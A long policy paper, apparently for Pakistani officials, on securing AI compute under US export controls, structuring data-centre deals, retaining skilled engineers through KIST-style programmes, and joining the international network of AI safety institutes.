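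The Bureau of Industry and Security's November regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on to China. American-owned companies can still ship chips to their own operations in those five countries if they report the shipments. The exemption does not cover Pakistan, so even an American cloud company would need a licence there.

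The most important part for Pakistan is that a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide a large amount of computing power from advanced American chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H200s.

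The Karachi data centre with roughly 3,000 accelerators could therefore cross the threshold by renting a quarter of its machines to one Chinese firm, if they are all of that class. Spreading the work over several sites would not avoid this, because the rule counts together data centres that operate as a single network. The rule also applies if the customer changes long after the chips arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security is considering import restrictions and a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion, so a careless lease in Karachi could also hurt Pakistani exporters in unrelated industries.

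### What other countries have obtained

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two AI companies, Abu Dhabi's G42 and the Saudi state-backed HUMAIN, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Soliman (2026) notes in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that the approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Washington has not published. He wants Washington to publish the requirements and set a timetable between approval and delivery, because newer chips soon replace the most advanced ones.

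In return, the Emirates had promised in the outline agreement of May 2025 to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those built at home. Press reports at the time described a quota of 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the country. Six months later, G42's first authorisation came to about a third of its yearly share. Soliman calls the Gulf approvals a "plug-and-play" framework that South Asia could also use. The paperwork may be easy to copy, but South Asian countries don't have the Gulf's money to offer.

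India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, a little under half of it for computing. It signed up private data-centre companies instead of buying chips, and pays up to 40% of the bill when a start-up, university or public body rents from them. By late 2025 the pool held about 38,000 accelerators, at an average price of roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The companies carry the risk that their chips will go out of date. Large users could take much of the capacity, though. The government promised one start-up, Sarvam, 4,096 of Nvidia's H100s for six months to train a model.

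Kenya's case is closer to Pakistan's. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package built around a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. The first phase, of 100 megawatts (MW), was due within two years of a final agreement, and the companies spoke of expanding to 1,000 MW. The project stalled. The companies reportedly wanted the government to pay for a fixed amount of capacity every year, and Kenya would not guarantee as much as they asked. Electricity supply was also a problem, since 1,000 MW is more than 40% of the country's peak demand.

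A deal with a Chinese supplier can fall through quickly. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend accelerators by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, after it drew attention in Washington.

### What the American and Chinese sellers offer

Washington is trying to make such deals routine through the American AI Exports Program, in which companies form consortia to offer a "full stack" of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. CW Pakistan's *Washington Launches AI Export Initiative To Cement US Leadership* (2026) reports that each proposal had to name its target markets, and that firms from "countries of concern", which include China, could not take part. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. In mid-November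 the Commerce Department picked the first 33 packages under the programme's new name, the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

In *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, Stan (2026) reports that American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a menu, and that the chosen consortia get faster export-control reviews, help in government talks and priority referrals for federal finance. The law firm Pillsbury names the ExportAI initiative, which the US Export-Import Bank launched in May, as one possible source of that finance. For a country that needs a licence for every shipment, the faster review is probably the most valuable of these benefits.

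Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering the full stack. This suits Pakistan better because it can ask for chips, installation and training without an American data-management system it doesn't need. Pakistani officials should also ask which of the 33 packages name Pakistan as a target market, since a consortium that has told Washington it wants to sell to Pakistan has a reason to bargain.

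*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, June 2026) argues that the US administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not just to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Poorer countries have the most to gain from that change. American companies will build in Abu Dhabi without diplomatic help, but a site in Karachi may need cheap finance or political risk insurance before any investor will consider it.

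It is easier to open talks with China about computing power, but harder to get a definite offer. *H200 exports mark reset in US-China chip war* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that Pakistan has been in talks with a Huawei vice-president about AI infrastructure. It also cites an estimate by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's older H100, so it takes around 1,670 of them to match 1,000 H100s. Huawei makes fewer than a million a year, too few to meet demand in China. The performance gap may also widen, since the two companies' plans show that by 2028 Nvidia's best chip will move data in and out of memory more than five times as fast as Huawei's.

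Chinese chips also carry a legal risk. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could breach American export rules, because Huawei probably relied on American technology to design or make them. A ministry might accept that risk for a small system that only runs open-weight models, but a bank with American business shouldn't.

Much of what the American and Chinese sides have signed with Pakistan so far is not binding. China Economic Net's *Chinese firm signs deal on data centres, digital services with Pakistan* (2026) describes an October 2026 memorandum, one of 34 memorandums and agreements from one conference, in which a Beijing e-commerce company agreed to pursue "green data centres" in Sindh. Arab News' *US firm Datarocx joins hands with Pakistan’s Data Vault* (2025) quotes the American firm's chief executive on "meaningful, long-term capital", but the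 companies did not disclose an amount or a timetable.

### What Pakistan has

The country's AI computing is small, new and mostly private. The largest known collection of accelerators is still in Karachi. Arab News' *Pakistan launches first locally hosted AI cloud* (2025) describes a partnership in which the Karachi company Data Vault rents out chips through the mobile operator Telenor Pakistan. In July 2026 the state-owned National Telecommunication Corporation signed a three-year agreement with Data Vault for the public sector. *Govt to Upgrade AI Infrastructure Across Public Sector in 3-Year Plan* (Bilal, 2026) reports that the company will supply H200, A100 and B200 accelerators and open-weight models such as Kimi K2 inside the corporation's data centres. Data Vault promises 99.9% availability, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year.

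This is close to the fallback service Pakistan needs, and the government should build on it before signing anything larger. The contract keeps the data under Pakistani law, but the managers still have to ensure the chips can keep running if Data Vault or Nvidia withdraws support.

On 24 July the prime minister opened Sky47 in Islamabad, an 8.5 MW site described as Pakistan's largest data centre. Pakistan Today's *PM inaugurates Sky47 data centre in Islamabad* (2026) reports that the company planned a second, 5 MW site at Port Qasim in Karachi for September. The prime minister said that the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, had supervised the construction. Military supervision may have helped Sky47 finish quickly, but it could make American chips harder to get, because licensing officers look for military users. A separate civilian operator with its own accounts and an open customer list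 would make a licence application easier to defend.

Pakistan's biggest offer is electricity. In May 2025 its finance ministry announced that it would set aside 2,000 MW for data centres and Bitcoin mining in a first phase. For most of the year, the country can generate much more power than it uses. Umer puts its installed capacity at over 46,000 MW, much of it idle as households and factories switch to solar panels. The government's contracts commit it to paying many power plants to be available even when they generate nothing, so selling the spare output for more than the cost of the fuel would bring in money.

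The IMF asked for an explanation within days. In July 2025 the head of the power ministry told a Senate committee that the Fund had not accepted a proposed special rate of 22 to 23 rupees a unit, about 8 US cents, because it feared that cheap power for favoured industries would distort the market. The Fund had grounds to worry because, according to Arab News, the power sector had about $5.7 billion in unpaid bills at the end of that year. In March 2026 Umer still described the 2,000 MW as something policymakers had "discussed". If an 8.5 MW site is the largest in the country, every data centre has so far received less than half of one per cent of the planned 2,000 MW.

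### From megawatts to accelerators

Megawatt figures can sound impressive, so it helps to convert them into chips. Soliman estimates that 1,000 MW can run roughly 500,000 advanced chips, or about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the processors, networking and cooling around it. Dividing a site's power in kilowatts by two therefore gives the number of chips it can run, and multiplying that number by $55,000 gives the cost of the hardware.

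| | Power | Accelerators | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Qasim, planned | 5 MW | 2,500 | $138 million |
| Sky47, Islamabad | 8.5 MW | 4,250 | $234 million |
| One Gulf authorisation | 70 MW | 35,000 | $1.9 billion |
| Pakistan's 2025 power offer | 2,000 MW | 1,000,000 | $55 billion |

For the Gulf, power is calculated from the number of chips, rather than the reverse. The chip counts in the two Pakistani rows are upper limits, because both sites will also house ordinary servers. Even if both sites held only accelerators, their chips and the 3,000 in Karachi would total 9,750, or 28% of what one Gulf company may buy. The gap in computing power is larger than the gap in chip numbers, because a GB300 does common AI calculations about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

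The last row shows that Pakistan lacks capital. It has offered enough electricity for 28 authorisations the size of the Gulf's, but using it all would take $55 billion for hardware and perhaps another $20 billion for buildings and cooling (about $10 million per megawatt). The total is three and a half times the State Bank's reserves.

Cheap power does little to attract that sort of investment. An accelerator that draws 2 kilowatts all year uses 17,520 units of electricity, which cost about $1,450 at the rate the IMF turned down. The hardware costs nearly $14,000 a year over a four-year life. Power is therefore about a tenth of the total, and a discount of three cents a unit would cut an investor's costs by less than 4%. The same discount on 2,000 MW would cost Pakistan $526 million a year. Investors in data centres care more about getting a grid connection soon and having uninterrupted power.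 In countries where companies wait years for a connection, a site that is ready in twelve months is valuable. However, Pakistan's surplus shrinks on summer evenings, when solar panels stop producing and air conditioners are still running.

### How deals go wrong

Pakistan has already tried to attract foreign investors into an industry it could not afford to build itself, electricity generation. Its 1994 power policy offered private companies about 6.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour for the first ten years, with payments tied to the dollar and backed by the state. Investors arrived quickly and built thousands of megawatts. But the contracts required payment for capacity whether or not anyone used it, and demand grew more slowly than planners had expected. By 1998 the government was in a bitter dispute with several companies. Later contracts, including those for Chinese-built plants, kept many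 of the same terms, and consumers are still paying for them.

A data-centre owner who asks Pakistan to commit to a fixed amount of capacity each year is asking for the same kind of guarantee, as the companies in Kenya reportedly were. In one respect, this guarantee would be worse than the one for the power plants. A turbine that nobody needed in 1998 could still produce useful electricity in 2010, but an accelerator loses most of its value in about four years, so a ten-year guarantee would continue for about six years after that.

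Buyers lose money fastest when chips sit idle. An accelerator rented out around the clock at $3 an hour earns about $26,000 in its first year. If rents fall by a quarter each year, it earns $72,000 over four years, more than the $55,000 it cost. If it spends the first year in storage because the site lacks a transformer or a trained operator, it earns only $46,000 over the remaining three, which is less than its purchase price even before electricity. Buyers should therefore order chips last, once the building has power and the first customers have signed.

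Dollar debt can bankrupt even a busy site if its customers pay in rupees. A loan of $55 million for 1,000 accelerators is worth about Rs15 billion today. Between early 2022 and September 2023, the price of a dollar rose from around Rs178 to over Rs300. A similar fall in the rupee would push the same loan above Rs25 billion. Sites that sell to foreign customers are safer, although the new American rule shuts them out of much of the Chinese market.

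India's method avoids most of these problems. If Pakistan paid 40% of the rent on 1,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, it would spend at most $7 million a year. It would pay only for hours that somebody used, and it could stop at the end of any year. Falling prices, which are a reason to delay buying accelerators, would reduce the cost of renting them. Some of the money would go to research that leads nowhere, and officials would have to cap what any one company can claim.

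### Clauses to ask for

For a foreign-owned site in Pakistan, the negotiators should try to get the following terms in writing:

- **Local share.** Pakistani users may buy 10% of the site's computing power at the owner's cost. The contract should define the share by performance, not by number of chips, so that it grows when the owner upgrades.
- **Model access.** The owner offers every model that it sells to ordinary business customers elsewhere, on the same day and at the same price, and runs it on the local machines.
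- **Notice of withdrawal.** The owner gives six months' notice of a commercial exit, and the state may then buy the hardware at its written-down value, as far as American re-export rules allow.
- **Training.** Pakistani engineers hold half of the operating posts by the second year, including some with full administrator rights.
- **Power price.** The price never falls below the cost of generation, and the site cuts its use for an agreed number of hours at the summer peak.
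- **Deadlines.** Land and grid connections return to the state if the owner has not installed an agreed capacity within 18 months.

The local share is worth negotiating hard for. If the site had 35,000 accelerators, as many as one Gulf authorisation covers, a tenth would be 3,500, more than the Karachi centre has now. But that share would rent for about $61 million a year at $2 per accelerator-hour, while a discount of three cents per kilowatt-hour on the whole site's electricity is worth only $18 million. So Pakistan can reasonably expect a right to buy the capacity at cost, but not to get it free.

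No investor will accept the whole list. If Pakistan has to make concessions, it should start with the price of the local share and keep the deadlines. The deadlines don't burden honest investors, and they screen out those who only want to hold the land.

### Hosting in return for frontier access

More ambitiously, a country could provide land and power for a frontier company's data centre in return for a promise that it will never lose access to the company's best models. OpenAI has sold a commercial version of this deal, called OpenAI for Countries, since May 2025. OpenAI helps governments build local capacity and adapts ChatGPT for their citizens, and the partner country helps to pay. The United Arab Emirates signed up first, for a planned 1,000 MW campus.

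The idea has some logic. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon observed that a mining company has more bargaining power than the host government before it digs, but less afterwards, because it cannot take the mine away. A data centre also ties its owner to one place, so Pakistan could cut off the company's electricity if the company cut off service to its ministries.

Vernon's reversal would be weaker and shorter for chips. A copper mine stays valuable for decades, but a data centre needs new hardware every few years, so the owner regains its bargaining power each time the host wants an upgrade. The host's bargaining power also depends on the size of the site. If a frontier company runs 10,000 MW around the world, a 100 MW site in Pakistan is 1% of its capacity. Losing that site would be a minor problem for the company, much less serious than losing the Emirati campus.

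The company may also not be free to keep its promise, which is a worse problem. Anthropic had to shut down its models in June 2026 even though it wanted them back on sale. In the earlier example, a supplier had a 5% chance of cutting Pakistan off in a given year, and government orders accounted for four of those five percentage points. A perfect guarantee from the company would remove only the remaining point. Suppose that a year without frontier models would cost software exporters a fifth of their $4.6 billion in sales, or $920 million. The guarantee would then be worth about $9 million a year, while a power discount of three cents per kilowatt-hour for a 100 MW site would cost $26 million a year.

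The same promise from the American government could be worth up to $46 million a year, because it would cover all five points. On these invented but plausible figures, Pakistan could justify the discount if the promise removed more than 57% of the risk. Pakistan should therefore include the American government in any bargain, for example by asking it to exempt a named list of hospitals, power companies and cyber defenders from future export orders. A takeoff would make the promise far more valuable, but it would also give the American government its strongest reason yet to break it.

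Pakistan can't offer enough to get a guarantee of that kind. It has electricity, though not at every hour, and 241 million people, most of whom spend very little on software. The federal service for 50,000 officials would bring a supplier at most $6.6 million a year, while a 100 MW site would require an investment of $3.75 billion. The Emirates could put up the capital themselves and promise to build in America as well. For now, a Pakistani negotiator has a better chance of persuading a frontier company to rent a few megawatts at Port Qasim to serve its local customers, at an unsubsidised power price, with a tenth of the capacity reserved for Pakistani users.

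## Training skilled people and giving them reasons to stay or return

Pakistan would gain little from a tenth of the computing power at Port Qasim without engineers who know how to use it, and foreign employers are already hiring those engineers. The government plans to train a million people, but it needs perhaps 100 very good ones for the work described so far, from testing models to patching servers.

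### Who is leaving

Pakistan's emigration bureau registered 763,526 people for work abroad in 2025 and 476,238 in the first ten months of 2026 (Farooqi, *763,526 seek overseas jobs in 2025*, 2026). Most were labourers and drivers bound for the Gulf. The 2025 total included 5,947 engineers and 1,564 computer analysts, the category closest to software. Monthly registrations fell by a quarter in 2026, but by only about an eighth among engineers and computer analysts. *No letup in brain drain as thousands leave country* (The News, 2026) lists 18,352 highly educated and 13,657 highly skilled workers among those who left in 2025, together about 4% of the total.

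These figures miss many of the people who matter most. PIPS's *Pakistan’s Brain Drain or Brain Gain* (2026), a policy paper from an Islamabad research institute, explains that the bureau records only workers who leave on work permits. It can miss people who go abroad as students or immigrants, move on from a third country, or find work after arriving on a visit visa. Britain alone granted 30,781 study visas to Pakistanis in 2025, about 20 for every computer analyst the bureau registered. Not all of those students chose computing, and some will come home, but the bureau's figures don't count returns either.

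LinkedIn profiles provide some of the missing data. *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI*, a World Bank project by Liu and Khurana, found that between two and three highly skilled people left Pakistan in 2022 for every one who arrived. Liu and Khurana call this a partial view because it covers only LinkedIn users.

Nobody seems to have counted Pakistan's AI researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, came closest by tracing researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference. In its 2022 data, Pakistan is one of the smaller Asia-Pacific countries that top-tier researchers come from, but it isn't among the places where they work. An opinion article in The News, *AI brain drain or AI breakthrough*, describes a small group of elite researchers in frontier laboratories in North America, Europe and East Asia, but gives no number. Emigration figures also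 don't include the many AI professionals who, according to the article, stay in Pakistan and work remotely for foreign firms.

### What a country loses and gains

When an engineer emigrates, her country loses her skills, the tax on her salary and any company she might have founded. But the country may gain remittances and business contacts. It may even end up with more engineers, because other people study engineering in the hope of a foreign salary and most of them never leave.

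*Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) tested this last idea on nurses in the Philippines. The United States sharply increased visas for foreign nurses in 2000 and abruptly cut them in 2007. The study compared provinces that had long sent nurses to America with provinces that had sent few, before and after each change. For every additional nurse who went abroad, about nine more qualified at home. Nationally, nursing enrolment rose from 90,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 in 2006, then fell after the visa cut. An unrelated trend is unlikely to explain both the rise and the fall.

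The national totals show a smaller gain. *Brain drain or brain gain* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, counts 113,775 newly licensed Filipino nurses and 26,835 departures to the United States between 2000 and 2006, or about four new nurses for each departure. The new students were also weaker on average, since pass rates in the licensing exam fell, and most had switched from other subjects. The gain depended on private colleges that could open nursing courses quickly.

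Emigration did more harm in Italy. *Emigration and Entrepreneurial Drain* (Anelli, Basso and colleagues, 2023) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the emigration rate reduced the number of new firms by 4.8%. Part of the drop came from people who stayed founding fewer firms. Weak local business can also cause emigration, so to isolate emigration's effect, the paper relies on people's tendency to follow earlier emigrants from the same area. If a town's emigrants had mostly gone to Germany, a German boom would draw more people out of it than out of a town with ties to France, whatever the state of the town's own economy. The estimate could be wrong if a German boom affected the town in other ways, such as through trade.

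Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of workers. A college can train a web developer in a year or two, so the prospect of a job in Dubai may well leave Pakistan with more web developers than it would otherwise have. Batista and colleagues cite a similar result for India, where a 10% rise in the earnings of Indians in the United States increased IT employment in India by 5.8%. But an engineer who can run a large cluster of accelerators or lead the defence of a power grid needs perhaps ten years of experience, so a college can't train a replacement in time.

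Remittances do little to make up for losing people like her. PIPS cites research showing that temporary workers in the Gulf often send home more than emigrants who settle abroad with their families. The government therefore has little reason to discourage ordinary programmers from leaving, but good reason to spend heavily on keeping a small group of specialists.

### South Korea's research institute and Taiwan's science park

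By one count, about 97% of Korean scientists and 88% of Korean engineers who had studied abroad were still there in 1967. President Park Chung-hee had founded the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) in 1966, with American aid, partly to bring some of them back. Its first director, the metallurgist Choi Hyung-sup, interviewed candidates in the United States and Europe and chose 18 for the first group.

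Choi paid them about three times as much as a professor at a national university, but a fraction of what they could earn in America. According to a story often told in Korea, Park saw that several of the salaries were higher than his own and approved the payroll anyway. KIST also provided housing and helped with their children's schooling. A special law let it plan its work and spend its money without the usual government approvals. It earned part of its income from contracts with companies, so its researchers had to work on problems that Korean firms would pay to solve.

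By 1980, Korean government programmes had brought back only about 550 scientists and engineers, roughly half of them for temporary stays. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) mattered despite the small numbers because it concentrated its returnees in one place and gave them equipment, colleagues and customers.

Taiwan opened the Hsinchu Science Park in December 1980, next to two technical universities and a state research institute. It offered companies tax breaks and low-interest loans, and it built a bilingual school for children who had grown up in California. Few emigrants came back at first, but many more did from about 1990, as Taiwan's chip companies grew and American ones laid off engineers. By 2000 several thousand returnees worked in the park, and returnees had founded roughly 110 of its nearly 300 companies. AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies who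 studied both Hsinchu and Silicon Valley, emphasised that many of these engineers never fully moved back but travelled constantly between the two, bringing customers, capital and technical news each way.

Pakistan has no industry like Taiwan's to attract people, and a takeoff may not leave it ten years to wait. KIST is the better model because the state was the employer and could hire the first group within months. But Pakistan shouldn't count on many returnees. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study followed up 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. It found 87 still working at such institutions, even though China could offer them well-funded laboratories and large companies. Return is more common among skilled workers in general. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) counts 132,000 highly skilled people moving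 to India in 2025 and suggests, based on the countries they left, that many were returning Indians. However, 357,000 left India.

### Pakistan's own attempt

Pakistan tried a version of both policies after 2002, when the government set up the Higher Education Commission under the chemist Atta-ur-Rahman. Its Foreign Faculty Hiring Program offered academics from abroad several times the local salary. Several hundred came, many of them Pakistani emigrants. The program worked best where a university hired a whole group. The Abdus Salam School of Mathematical Sciences in Lahore recruited mathematicians mostly from Eastern Europe, and in 2011 the European Mathematical Society named it an emerging regional centre of excellence. But most contracts were temporary, and academics who came for the higher salary had little reason to stay after their contracts ended.

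The commission also sent several thousand Pakistanis abroad for doctorates. Each signed a bond to work in Pakistan for five years afterwards or repay the cost. Atta-ur-Rahman has said that over 97% returned. He credits research grants that scholars could apply for before they came home, though the bond probably helped too.

He was judging his own programme, and a return rate includes only people who finished. The completion rate is harder to work out because official totals mix scholars who dropped out with those still studying. If 20 of every 100 scholars dropped out and 97% of the rest came home, Pakistan would get about 78 people with doctorates for every 100 scholarships. Some of them would leave again when their bonds expired. Budget cuts in 2008 also delayed stipends for scholars abroad and stopped work on university projects at home, which gave others a reason to doubt the government's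 promises.

Scholarship students in Canada, Europe and the United States still have such doubts. They told Fareedi (2026), in *Over 317k workers seek jobs abroad*, that they hoped to return to Pakistan but would first judge whether conditions there were good enough. Experts in the same article complained of slow internet and sudden shutdowns. An engineer who loses her connection for two days may also lose her client. The government could fix part of this problem at almost no cost by ending the shutdowns.

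### Ways to keep people

The costs below are rough estimates.

| Instrument | Cost | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service bond | Administration only | Several years of work from each scholar | A foreign employer can pay it off |
| Salary supplement | $20,000 to $100,000 a year | A smaller gap with foreign pay | Resentment among other officials |
| Research compute | $17,500 a year per accelerator | Work that would otherwise require a move abroad | Waste if chips sit idle |
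| Remote work for foreign firms | None | Dollar income and current skills | The client comes first |
| Short visits by emigrants | $5,000 for three weeks | Recent technical knowledge | Little follow-up |
| Dual appointments | $30,000 a year for a quarter of someone's time | Senior judgement | Employers' secrecy rules |

Bonds work best on people with few foreign offers, who are also the people Pakistan is least likely to lose. A review by Batista and colleagues cites a survey of top students from five countries who earned $35,000 to $79,000 more a year after they migrated. With that extra income, an engineer could repay a $150,000 scholarship in two to four years, and a foreign employer that wanted her could repay it at once. A bond is still a reasonable condition for a free degree, but stricter limits on leaving would be a mistake. *Brain drain or brain gain*, a University of Michigan article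 by Platt, quotes Dean Yang, who co-wrote the review, advising governments against restricting emigration.

Remote work for foreign firms keeps skilled people in Pakistan, where they spend their salaries and can help in an emergency. The opinion article in The News treats it as a "digital" form of brain drain because foreign firms capture the value, but that is too harsh if the workers would otherwise emigrate. The government could sign up 200 remote workers as a cyber reserve and pay each of them $300 a day for ten days of drills and repairs a year, a total of $600,000 a year. Members would bring recent experience from foreign companies, though their foreign contracts would have to allow them to serve.

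Visits by experts living abroad cost little but are easily wasted. Digital Pakistan describes a meeting in Boston at which Pakistan's ambassador addressed more than 40 technology professionals and executives, who agreed to set up working groups on AI education and investment. Such a group could start by listing specific jobs for visitors, such as a three-week check of the fallback service's security, and naming an official to carry out each visitor's advice. The policy from Pakistan's Ministry of IT & Telecom says only that the government should "consider" programmes for the diaspora.

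Dual appointments suit professors better than employees of frontier companies, who usually can't take a second job in the same field. Professors should disclose the second post to their university and research funders, because American prosecutors charged several scientists between 2018 and 2022 with hiding ties to Chinese talent programmes.

### What 100 people would cost

The core team would include the 30 engineers who test and adapt models and the ten who run the fallback service. The other 60 would work on cyber defence, public services and negotiations. The estimate assumes 70 staff at $40,000 a year, 20 senior specialists at $90,000, and ten leaders, mostly returnees, at $150,000. Even the leaders would earn far less than senior researchers at a frontier company, just as KIST's leaders earned low salaries by American standards.

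| | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Salaries | $18.3 million |
| Insurance and pensions, at 15% of salaries | $2.7 million |
| Loyalty bonus for the 30 senior people, at 20% of salary | $2.0 million |
| 100 rented accelerators | $5.3 million |
| Subscriptions to frontier models, at $5,000 a person a year | $1.5 million |
| Travel and visits | $0.9 million |
| Moving costs for ten returnees | $0.3 million |
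| Total | $31.0 million |

Keeping 100 skilled people on competitive terms for three years would cost about $31 million, or about $103,000 per person per year. If the same people cost $10,000 a year each on ordinary government pay scales, the competitive terms would add $28 million over the three years. The full $31 million would buy only about 560 accelerators. If foreign demand doubled the salaries the government had to match, and insurance, pensions and bonuses doubled too, the total would be about $54 million.

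Only people who stayed for all three years would receive the bonus. If it cut the share of staff leaving each year from a fifth to a tenth, 73% would remain after three years instead of 51%, at a cost of about two years' salary for each additional person kept. That is worth paying for a specialist who knows how the power grid's control systems fit together, but not for a junior tester the government could replace in three months.

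Besides money, the team would need a head with the freedom that KIST's director had, including the authority to hire, dismiss and set pay without going through the civil service. In return, an outside panel could review the work every year and publish its findings. Parliament should approve all three years of funding at the start, because few people would leave a job in California for a post that might lose its funding a year later.

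### Tighter American visa rules

The United States has made it harder for skilled foreigners to move there. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B visa petitions for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main route for foreign programmers. In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to citizens of 75 countries, including Pakistan. Foreigners already working in American laboratories also have reason to worry, because June's order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using two of the company's models.

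So far there is little sign that skilled people are losing interest in the United States. BCG found that cross-border moves by AI workers fell 12% in 2025, but the flow of talent into the United States kept growing. BCG defines AI workers loosely, including anyone who lists a skill such as data science. AI was also the only category in which the American share didn't grow.

Many of the people America turns away will probably go to the Gulf. According to The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026), the Emirates had a net inflow of 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, compared with 1.22 for the United States. Pakistan can't match Dubai's salaries, but the flight from Karachi takes about two hours, so Pakistanis who move there could easily come back to work for a few days a month.

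Layoffs abroad may offer the best chance to recruit emigrants. H-1B workers who lose their jobs usually have 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the United States. If a takeoff led American software companies to dismiss thousands of engineers, some experienced Pakistanis would have to decide within two months where to live. A ministry that takes six months to fill a post would be too slow to hire them, so the core team could keep a list of emigrants willing to return, interview them in advance and promise an offer within two weeks.

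### Skills that would keep their value

AI will probably take over routine coding first, then a growing share of research. Skills should keep their value longest where they depend on authority that models lack or on local facts missing from their data.

Testing AI systems takes both professional skill and local knowledge. A model can write thousands of medical questions in Urdu, but a doctor in Multan has to judge which wrong answers would harm her patients, who may describe their symptoms in words that aren't in textbooks. In security, AI may soon find and fix flaws better than anyone in Islamabad, but the government will still need someone who knows that a provincial treasury depends on an unlisted server and has the authority to shut it down at any hour.

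Putting AI into public services is slow because people have to change how they do their jobs. For example, an engineer in a land office has to find out why clerks keep a second, handwritten register before she can replace it, and an official has to answer for any deed the system gets wrong. Narayanan expects people to keep doing this kind of work between automated tasks. Negotiation needs the fewest people. A dozen lawyers, power engineers and diplomats who understand export rules could handle the compute deals. They could use AI to check contracts, but only they could commit the state.

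None of these jobs is permanently safe from automation. An AI agent with access to government networks might map every server in an afternoon, and citizens may come to trust automated decisions. This favours three-year contracts over permanent posts and weakens the case for new doctoral scholarships in fast-moving parts of AI. Someone who began a PhD in 2027 would finish around 2032 and complete a five-year service bond around 2037. A placement of three to twelve months with a foreign hospital, security firm or AI company would bring useful knowledge home much sooner.

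A takeoff could also reverse the gain from emigration. In the Philippines, the number of new nursing graduates kept rising until 2009, two years after the visas ran out, because students had enrolled during the boom. A Pakistani who started a computer science degree in 2025 will graduate in 2029 and might find that foreign demand for junior programmers has collapsed. Universities can limit the damage by combining computing with nursing, accounting, agriculture or electrical engineering, so graduates have another field to work in.

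### A million trainees

The national AI policy sets a target of 200,000 trainees a year, or one million over five years. It also calls for 10,000 trainers by 2027. Each trainer would then teach one class of 20 a year, so 1,000 full-time trainers teaching ten classes each could train the same number of people. The policy also plans 20,000 paid internships a year, enough for one trainee in ten.

The target makes little sense as a way into AI jobs. Pakistani technology companies are already hiring fewer beginners, and AI is improving fastest at the basic coding that short courses usually teach. Business Recorder cites a World Bank finding that jobs in South Asia requiring AI skills pay about 30% more than similar office jobs. But the workers in those jobs may already have been more skilled, and the premium would probably shrink if hundreds of thousands of people earned the same certificate.

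A million trainees is a more sensible target for general education. It would be a little over 1% of Pakistan's labour force, which PIPS puts at 85.6 million. A nurse who learns to check an AI system's advice, or a tax officer who learns to recognise a forged invoice, already has a job where the skill is useful. At Rs10,000 per person, a short course for 200,000 such workers would cost Rs2 billion a year, or about $7 million. A six-month coding course at Rs100,000 per person would cost ten times as much and leave most of its graduates looking for work.

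The ministry should therefore give most places to people who already work in clinics, schools, farms, factories and government offices, and rewrite the courses at least once a year. It should judge the programme by how many trainees still use what they learned six months later. A random sample of 2,000 trainees would give that share to within about two percentage points. The ministry could stop paying for any course that fewer than half of its trainees found useful.

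## Taking part in AI safety institutes and scientific panels

The specialists who test AI models for Pakistan's ministries could also staff an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their institutes in an international network, but Pakistan is not a member. Pakistan could best contribute knowledge of languages and local frauds that the network's joint tests have not covered.

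### Tests, research and advice

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an institute three functions: testing, research and guidance. If a developer cooperates, testers can examine its model before release by trying to get it to write malicious code or help plan a biological attack. They may also measure how much further a novice gets with the model's help than without it. After the release, they can repeat the tests on each update. The institute's research improves these tests. It also gives guidance, such as advising a health minister on whether a model is safe enough for hospitals, which the model's seller can't judge impartially.

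CSIS compares the work of safety institutes to that of the American road-safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. That agency can also order recalls, but most safety institutes have no such power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Its American counterpart also relies on agreements with companies. In May 2026 it reached deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026).

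### How Kenya joined the network

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members in July 2026.

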